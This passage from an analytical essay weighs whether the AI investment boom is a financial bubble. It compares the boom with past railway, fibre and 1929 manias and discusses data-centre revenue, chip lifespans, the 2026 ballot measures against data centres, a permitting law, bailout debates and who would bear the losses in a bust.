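| Size and life of the investment | Small or long-lasting | British railways in the 1840s, at 15–20% of GDP | 3–4% of GDP over four years, in assets that last about nine years |
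| Whether it built anything useful | British railways, American fibre | Much of Japan's electronics investment in the 1980s | Chips that age quickly |
| Who loses the money | Many people losing a little each (the internet) | Banks (British railways in the 1860s) | Big technology companies, insurers and pension funds |

The magazine compared AI with ten past bubbles and concluded, by its own "rough-and-ready reckoning", that only the three great railway busts of the 19th century ranked worse. The order of the top places is debatable because it depends on how much weight each factor gets. The British railways of the 1840s, for example, appear among the worst for size but among the best for usefulness.

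The Economist made this assessment in 2025, when large technology companies owed only 2% of the debt in the investment-grade bond market. They have borrowed far more since then, so lenders would now bear more of the losses.

A fall in share prices could do more harm now than in 2000, because shares make up about 30% of American households' net worth, compared with 26% at the peak of the internet boom. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, estimates that consumer spending changes by about 14 cents for every dollar of financial wealth gained or lost. At that rate, a $5 trillion loss on shares would cut spending by about $700 billion, as much as the four largest AI spenders are investing in 2026. At five cents per dollar, which is closer to many older estimates, the cut would be $250 billion, less than 1% of GDP.

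Mendonca and Baily (2026) accept that AI may be a bubble but say it "is not a threat to the financial system", noting that the assets and financing differ from those of 2008. Martin Baily chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers during the internet boom. The post-war record supports their view, because share bubbles have rarely led to banking crises without a housing bubble.

Judge (2026), who directs research on finance and democracy at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that the AI boom could end like other debt-financed booms even if the technology is different. Mendonca and Baily have better evidence about banks. But they wrote in March, before the Bank of England's November warning, and an unqualified assurance is hard to defend when lenders may not know their own exposure.

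### Can revenue cover the spending?

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, makes the most pessimistic case in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025). He argues that companies cannot earn back the more than $5 trillion they plan to spend on data centres between 2026 and 2030. He expects Chinese competition to push prices down while the cost of running AI models rises faster than revenue. In his view, companies will have to borrow heavily to buy chips that could be obsolete within two or three years. He predicts that shortages of equipment, workers and grid connections will stretch the time needed to build a large data centre from about two years to seven or more. He also claims that adding data and chips no longer improves the models much.

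That last claim was wrong. Rajan (2026), in *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, shares Storm's concern about debt but wrote in May that AI tools had improved rapidly and outperformed humans across many tasks. Construction delays are real, as Microsoft found in 2026, but they limit overbuilding, which partly undercuts Storm's prediction of a glut.

Storm's claim about revenue is less plausible now than when he made it. In 2025 MIT researchers found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. But at the end of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI released agents that could work through long projects on their own. Anthropic's revenue doubled in two months, and OpenAI was reportedly adding a billion dollars of annualised revenue a week. Thompson, who had been "very certain" that AI was a bubble because he thought revenue could not keep up with spending, changed his mind.

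Kedrosky did not. He and Thompson discussed whether the surge might be a "sugar high" that fades once most software engineers have adopted the new tools. In a 2026 follow-up paper, Storm still calls the data-centre boom a bubble and thinks AI companies' business models will probably never be profitable.

In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. This contradicts the strongest form of Storm's claim, at least for data centres already built. To also cover the data centres companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue must grow 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold over the two years. If it grew 40% a year, the rate Amazon expects for its whole cloud business, it would roughly double and cover about 73% of the combined cost. AI revenue may well grow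 faster than ordinary cloud revenue, and companies could still cancel some chip orders.

Prices are the other uncertainty. The July edition of CEPR's *AI Bubble Monitor* (2026), from a left-leaning Washington research group, has the headline "AI Sales: Going the Wrong Direction" and highlights the use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and the cloud companies' October results, which are better evidence, suggest that demand is strong. But if cheap models pull prices down, heavy use will bring in less money. Growing demand did not protect the fibre builders of the 1990s when prices collapsed.

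Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings argued in October 2025 that AI was more likely than not in a bubble. They kept that view in July 2026 in *Updating our AI bubble call* (Bernstein and Cummings 2026), although AI shares had risen about 25% since October. They think investors will lose patience if profits take too long to appear. They also expect stock market listings to make it easier for share prices to fall. Employees and early investors usually cannot sell until six months after a company lists, and one study attributed the internet crash partly to the end of such restrictions. SpaceX listed in June 2026, so on the usual terms its restrictions would end in December.

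In October 2025, Krugman compared AI with the British railway mania. Thirteen months later, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman (2026) declined to say whether AI was a bubble but asked whether investors had reached the moment when they look down and see that they have run off a cliff. By then, shares in the hyperscalers had fallen 27% from their peak, and the cost of insuring AI companies' debt against default had risen sharply. He still thinks AI may bring large economic gains but doubts that the companies building it can capture enough of them.

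### The comparison with the 1920s

Andrew Ross Sorkin, a New York Times journalist, published *1929*, a narrative history of the crash, in October 2025. He told interviewers that autumn that he was sure another crash would come but could not say when or how deep it would be. In The Irish Times (2025), the columnist Cliff Taylor saw a similarity between the 1920s and today in investors' belief that "this time is different". He concludes from 1929 and 2008 that heavy borrowing combined with complex ideas is dangerous. Like most economists, he does not think the crash alone caused the Depression.

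The lesson about borrowing applies to AI, but the borrowers are different. In 1929 people who bought shares owed much of the money, and their lenders could demand repayment the same day. Companies and special-purpose vehicles owe most of today's AI debt, and the Hyperion bonds do not fall due until 2049. That makes a sudden spiral of forced sales less likely, though hedge funds that borrow to buy AI shares can still be forced to sell.

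Brent Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Maryland, makes a more systematic comparison. He and his colleague David Kirsch studied 58 technologies and identified four features that tend to produce bubbles: great uncertainty about the technology's value, companies devoted entirely to it, inexperienced investors and a compelling story. Goldfarb gave AI 8 out of 8, according to a *WIRED* article quoted in *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in*. The closest matches to AI were radio and aviation in the 1920s.

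Goldfarb made that judgement in 2025, when ordinary investors could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies have since filed to sell shares to the public, so AI now fits his second feature better. None of the four features involves debt. RCA's shareholders lost most of their money after 1929, but radio shares were too small a part of the market to have caused the bank failures that followed.

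James Galbraith (2026), in *Entropy Economics from the Great Crash to the Strait of Hormuz*, doubts that anyone has fully explained the Depression. He is sympathetic to John Maynard Keynes's 1930 explanation that companies lost faith in future profits and stopped buying equipment, which made demand collapse. If Keynes was right, the size of AI investment matters more than the price of AI shares. If the four largest AI spenders halved their investment, American demand would fall by about 1% of GDP, or less if imported chips are excluded. British railway investment fell by twice as much between 1847 and 1848.

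The Levy Institute's *Minsky’s Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash* attributes 40% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to AI-related spending. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so that contribution would disappear if spending levelled off, and growth could slow even if spending never fell.

### Growing use, losing investors

Odlyzko told Tech Brew that bubbles come from misjudging a venture's prospects, usually by being too optimistic. He compares AI with the railways, whose traffic kept growing after their share prices collapsed. Internet use also kept growing after 2000, so the pattern is fairly reliable, though canals are an exception. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) points out that railways made many canals redundant, and suggests that a better kind of AI could do the same to today's language models.

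Greater use of new capacity does not guarantee more profit for whoever built it. British railways took in more money after the mania, but they had to spread it over far more track. The leading companies may not survive. The Economist cites a history by Alasdair Nairn, who found that the largest electric-lighting companies of the late 19th century all changed hands when they ran short of cash. The Economist doubts that all of the Magnificent Seven and the biggest AI start-ups will still exist in a decade.

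David Sicilia, an economic historian at the University of Maryland, expects the AI boom to end more messily than the internet boom did. Investors are betting on many different uses of AI, so enthusiasm for some could evaporate while enthusiasm for others lasts for years. In September 2025, Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech thought the boom was already deflating, but AI shares rose for most of the following year, so he was either early or wrong.

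### Do bubbles leave something useful behind?

Some investors and commentators welcome bubbles. They argue that no one would build a national railway or fibre network if every mile had to pay for itself from the start, so society needs a period when investors are too optimistic. *The Benefits of Bubbles*, published in the influential technology newsletter Stratechery, draws on Carlota Perez's work to argue that the manias of past technological revolutions were necessary. Others distinguish a "good" industrial bubble, which leaves real assets behind, from a "bad" financial one. In *AI's double bubble trouble*, John Thornhill (2025) thinks the AI boom is probably both.

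In the interview *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), Perez says that financial frenzies pay for experiments with new technology but do not bring about golden ages. She says governments have to do that by giving investment a direction, restraining monopolies and finance, and spreading the gains through welfare, education and public works. She thinks they failed to do so after the crashes of 2000 and 2008, when they supplied free money that let speculation continue.

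Perez also sees AI as part of the information revolution that began in the 1970s, much as plastics were part of the age of mass production, and not as a technological revolution of its own. *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) said the world was already on the threshold of a golden age and did not predict a crash. By August 2025 she was more pessimistic, telling John Thornhill that she had "not seen a golden age happening without a crash", according to The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). She warned that high global debt could turn a burst AI bubble into "gigantic instability".

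Perez's theory does not predict another crash if AI belongs to the information revolution and the crashes of 2000 and 2008 were that revolution's crash. Her warning therefore rests more on her view of today's debt and speculation than on the historical pattern. *In the press*, on her website, lists many articles from 2026 that apply her theory to AI, but no new statement from her that year. It also quotes Eichengreen, who credited her in 2022 with describing how bubbles "can be both destructive and generative".

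The strongest objection to the useful-bubble argument is that chips don't stay useful for long. Surplus fibre was still useful when video streaming arrived a decade later, but a chip left idle that long would be nearly worthless. Thornhill cites an estimate by technology analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren that about a third of AI capital spending goes on short-lived assets such as chips, which stay useful for the most advanced work for about three years. On that estimate, about $490 billion of the four companies' $730 billion in 2026 spending would buy things that could outlast a bust, such as buildings and power connections. If all four divided their spending as Alphabet does, the figure would be about $255 billion.

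Irish economist David McWilliams calls AI chips "digital lettuce" because they go out of date quickly. Fortune (2025) contrasts this with the view of market strategist Ed Yardeni, who points out that many American data centres from 2021 still run on their original chips. His evidence is limited because most of those data centres did ordinary computing, which depends less on having the newest equipment.

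Chips' short lives have advantages too. Azhar and Warren suggest that they may discipline investors, who must get their money back within a few years. Short lives would also end a glut sooner. Suppose an industry owns twice as many chips as it needs, each lasting six years, with their ages evenly spread. If it stopped buying, the surplus would be gone in three years even without growth in demand. Chipmakers would suffer most, since they would sell almost nothing in that time. By contrast, British railways were still paying low dividends two decades after their mania.

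### Why AI might be different

Optimists point to the size of the possible gains, as well as to profitable spenders and paying customers. The Economist quotes investors at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, who expect AI to be at least as important as the Industrial Revolution. Thornhill adds that software companies can spread worldwide much faster than railways could. AI is also speeding up research in fields such as biotechnology and robotics, and AI companies could themselves move into drug discovery, health care or driverless cars. They might then keep more of the gains than railway companies, which mostly earned fares and freight charges while their customers and nearby landowners benefited.

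The builders' earnings from AI depend as much on how much of the added output they keep as on how much AI adds. The table shows how much extra output AI would have to produce for the largest spenders to earn about $400 billion a year by 2028, the amount they need according to the earlier rough calculation.

| Share of the extra output that goes to the builders | Extra output needed each year | As a share of American GDP |
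|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.8 trillion | 2.5% |
| 25% | $1.6 trillion | 5% |
| 10% | $4 trillion | 12.5% |

Customers abroad also pay for AI, and the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, so the return doesn't have to come from the US economy alone. Even so, with a 10% share, AI would have to transform the economy within a few years just for its builders to earn an ordinary return.

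EconoFact describes a "profitability bust", in which AI makes the economy more productive but competition stops its developers from earning enough. Companies that use AI would then do well, while those that build it would shrink. Technology companies can also find ways to make large profits where most people have seen only losses, as Google and Facebook did with the internet after 2000. Even in a lasting boom, early leaders can fail, as the browser maker Netscape and the social network MySpace did.

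If AI earns enough to repay trillions of dollars of debt, Judge expects much of the money to come from doing work that people now do, with unprecedented job losses. That would be good for lenders but could still be bad for the economy, at least for a time. People who lose their jobs also buy less, which complicates the optimists' case.

Kedrosky says that if AI avoided a crash, it would be the first infrastructure boom of its kind in modern economic history to do so. But Warren and Gildea count roughly 200 booms in the past three centuries that required a physical build-out, and only about three in four ended in a bust, after which shares fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. The other 50 or so did not, though the count includes industries as small as British bicycle-making in the 1890s.

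## The politics of the AI build-out

The AI build-out already faces political opposition in the United States. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They chose to restrict or reject data centres in 40 of the 41 measures.

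### What voters objected to

Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures and Illinois seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). At least five Ohio communities banned all data centres, and four more banned those using over 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin measure requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

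Voters worried about electricity bills, water, noise and the land that data centres take up. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned against for years. These complaints are about living near a data centre and sharing a power grid with it, so a bust that stopped construction would ease some of them.

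Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so 40 out of 41 probably overstates national opposition. But polls still show that most people are hostile. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that TIME cited national polling in which 71% of Americans opposed building them. President Donald Trump replied that data centres lower local taxes.

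Share prices fell two days after the elections, partly because investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow construction. Town bans alone would hardly slow it, since a developer can often build in the next county, but states could do much more. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the Democratic senator-elect in Texas, James Talarico, wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

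Delay would hurt borrowers most. A developer that has borrowed $1 billion at 7% owes $70 million in interest for every year a site is unfinished, and it collects no rent until the site opens.

### Washington speeds up construction

Within a month of the elections, Congress passed a law that should help data centres get power sooner. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act shortens the permitting process for power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. In *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, Blum (2026) calls power the biggest obstacle to getting AI infrastructure running. He also reports that any version of the bill was thought less likely to pass once Democrats took control the following year.

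The Senate approved the bill by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, voted for it, but the party's House leaders opposed it, saying it "guts the National Environmental Policy Act", as CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* reports. House Democrats voted 165 to 46 against it. Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

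The law partly answers the complaint about electricity bills by directing federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their own electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy. The estimate comes from the office of one of the bill's sponsors, which was citing a power consultancy. The contribution would average $5.5 billion a year, less than 1% of what the four largest AI spenders plan to invest in 2026. The law does little about noise or land.

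Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that the permitting law is a covert bailout. They take the term from the law professor Cheryl Block, who distinguished overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, from covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. They also count two federal decisions as covert bailouts. In August the SEC exempted some data-centre debt from important rules on packaging loans into securities, and on 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.

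"Bailout" is the wrong word for the permitting law, because Block's categories describe help for distressed businesses and the largest data-centre builders are very profitable. Versions of the reform had also stalled in Congress for decades, and renewable energy companies wanted it. The SEC exemption deserves more criticism than the permitting law, because it makes risky AI debt easier to sell just as the Bank of England is complaining that AI financing is opaque.

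Trump opposes regulating AI and told TIME that regulation could put companies out of business. Some of his own supporters disagree, largely because of jobs. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the broadcaster Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, ran episode after episode attacking AI companies, partly for destroying jobs. Republican lawmakers repeatedly tried to introduce bills on job losses and child safety, and the White House rebuffed them each time. Two Republican senators, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, also voted against the permitting law.

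### The dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company wanted banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" to help finance its infrastructure. A guarantee is a promise that taxpayers will repay a loan if the borrower cannot. Suppose lenders see a 5% chance each year that an AI company will default, and expect to lose 60% of their money if it does. To break even, they must charge about three percentage points of extra interest, or $3 billion a year on a $100 billion loan. A federal guarantee would save the company most of that. Taxpayers would take on the risk, and the public might not notice until a default cost taxpayers $60 billion.

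Friar withdrew the remark the same day, writing that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports that Altman also said taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI", reasoning that the United States had at least five leading AI developers and that others would replace any that failed (Newsio, 2025). Officials then told Bloomberg that a backstop was not being considered.

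Sacks's argument works for a single failure. WorldCom's network kept running while the company was bankrupt, and a failed AI developer's models and staff would probably find a buyer. The argument is weaker if investors lose faith in all the developers at once, because the likely buyers would be short of money too. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, argues that technology has no equivalent of a bank that is too big to fail. That is true of the companies, but their lenders include insurers and funds, which governments may find harder to let fail.

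By mid-2026 the discussion had moved from guarantees to ownership. In June Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, as it already had in Intel and IBM. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half, but no legal mechanism existed for either idea, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. In July Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give the government a 5% stake, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. In an interview that TIME published in October, Trump ruled out nationalising the developers but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

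A donated stake could make a later bailout more likely, though it is not itself a bailout, since the government pays nothing for it. At OpenAI's $850 billion valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, and a president who had boasted of that gain would not want to lose it.

The case for a government rescue of AI companies would rest on rivalry with China. In a podcast interview, Hendrix's *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* (2025), the technology journalist Brian Merchant said it was easy to imagine the government taking a stake in OpenAI, or backing it outright, if the company were in financial danger. Campaigners are trying to prevent a bailout in advance. On 20 November 2026 the Revolving Door Project asked Democrats, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances.

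### Who would lose money in a bust?

The effects of a bust are conjecture, though existing contracts and laws give some guide to the losses. Shareholders would lose first. They include millions of people saving for retirement through employer-sponsored 401(k) accounts, which mostly hold funds of shares and bonds. A 15% fall in the S&P 500 would cost a saver with $200,000 in a fund tracking the index $30,000.

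Ryan Cummings, who with Jared Bernstein had called AI a likely bubble, told Hendrix that share-price falls of 20–40% would probably cause a recession. He expected something like the internet bust or a little worse, but much less severe than 2008, when falling house prices hit the banks.

The public could also lose money on AI through life insurers, though this route is less obvious. Private credit firms own many AI-related assets, and many of their parent companies also own life insurers. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) describes these insurers as a dumping ground for bad loans. When a life insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its policyholders, usually up to a limit. The fund collects the money from other insurers, and many states let those insurers deduct some of it from their taxes. Taxpayers could therefore pay for part of an AI bust without any legislature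 voting for a rescue. The amount depends on how many AI loans the insurers hold, which outsiders cannot easily find out.

Trump said Loudoun County in Virginia made $1.5 billion from data centres. If companies stopped replacing their computers, revenue would shrink within a few years in counties that tax that equipment. States that had granted tax breaks would have less revenue to lose, but they could not recover the money they had already given up.

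Electricity customers could also pay. Sarah West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Hendrix that many data-centre deals leave local utilities and taxpayers "holding the bag". If a utility spent $500 million on lines for a site that then closed, and spread the cost over 200,000 households, each would owe $2,500. The new permitting law should reduce this risk if regulators make data centres pay for upgrades upfront. If regulators instead let data centres pay through their bills over many years, a site that closed would stop paying.

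### Would a bust bring stricter AI laws?

In the 1930s, a crash and a slump led to laws against the practices of the boom, and an AI bust might do the same. Some politicians are already hostile to AI companies. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the midterms, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Merchant thinks a bust would anger people more than the 2008 crisis did, because AI executives have spent years announcing that their products will replace workers. The public had no particular bankers to blame until Pecora's hearings in 1933, but voters already know who runs the AI companies.

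West told Hendrix that a bust could be a chance to lay the groundwork for stronger antitrust enforcement, especially against the cloud companies, though she doubted the political climate would support it. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer argues that policymakers should prepare now to refuse the companies' requests for help.

The opposite argument is that a bust would make AI look weaker and its companies more fragile, so regulation would seem less necessary. Trump's warning that rules could put companies out of business would sound more convincing if companies were already failing. Cummings expects the administration to try to restore share prices before helping people who have lost their jobs. A government trying to revive investment is unlikely to impose new costs on investors.

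The responses to the 1929 and 2000 crashes suggest that lawmakers mostly regulate the conduct that investigators have exposed. After the WorldCom scandal, for example, Congress passed an accounting law and left the internet largely alone. If that pattern holds, an AI bust would lead to rules on special-purpose vehicles, circular deals and insurers' holdings. Laws on what AI systems may do would more likely follow an accident or a wave of job losses.

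The first New Deal finance laws came more than three years after the 1929 crash, once voters had replaced both Congress and the president. A new Democratic majority takes its seats in January 2027, but Trump can veto its bills until January 2029.

### How voters might react

Funke and colleagues found that since 1950 the far right has gained much more after financial crises than after ordinary recessions. A fall in share prices alone is therefore a poor predictor of far-right gains. If Cummings is right that an AI bust would resemble the internet bust, its effect on extremist parties should be small. The risk is greater if losses spread through insurers and private credit to the banks, and the public has to cover them. Merchant's point about anger is a reason for caution, because industry leaders were not already so disliked when past busts began, but that point is a journalist's impression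 that nobody has tested.

It is harder to say which party would gain. Opponents of AI companies range from Bannon to Sanders, and governing parties usually lose support after a crisis. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, forecast that Democrats could build a lasting majority if AI collapsed, but only if they refused to rescue the industry. Both are linked to the Revolving Door Project and campaign for the policy they predict would be rewarded. The 1930s support only part of their forecast. Roosevelt backed the banks with public money and still won three more elections, but he also closed the insolvent ones and let Congress penalize bankers' worst practices.

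### If AI succeeds

Job losses could also cause political strain, even without a bust. Judge expects such losses if AI earns enough to repay its lenders. Cummings told Hendrix that nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. In either case, he recommends a broad safety net, including unemployment insurance, food aid and health coverage, because it would help people however they lost their jobs. He said the Trump administration has been cutting such programmes.

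The effect of a financial crisis on voting usually fades within a decade. The effect of displacement by AI might not, since a company that has automated an office has little reason to rehire when the economy recovers. White-collar workers who still have jobs could affect elections as much as those who lose them. King and colleagues found that the Nazis gained more from Germans who feared losing their livelihoods than from the unemployed. The United States is a much older democracy than Germany was, and a long democratic history was the best protection in the 1930s, but the same fear could still change many votes.

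Trump and Sanders have both discussed public ownership as a remedy, but at current prices it would give each American little. Divided among about 340 million Americans, a 5% stake in OpenAI would amount to a one-time payment of $125 each, and a 50% stake to $1,250. The stakes would be worth much more if AI replaced workers on a large scale, because the company's profits would then be far higher. But the government would have to acquire them before that happened, while the companies still needed its help.
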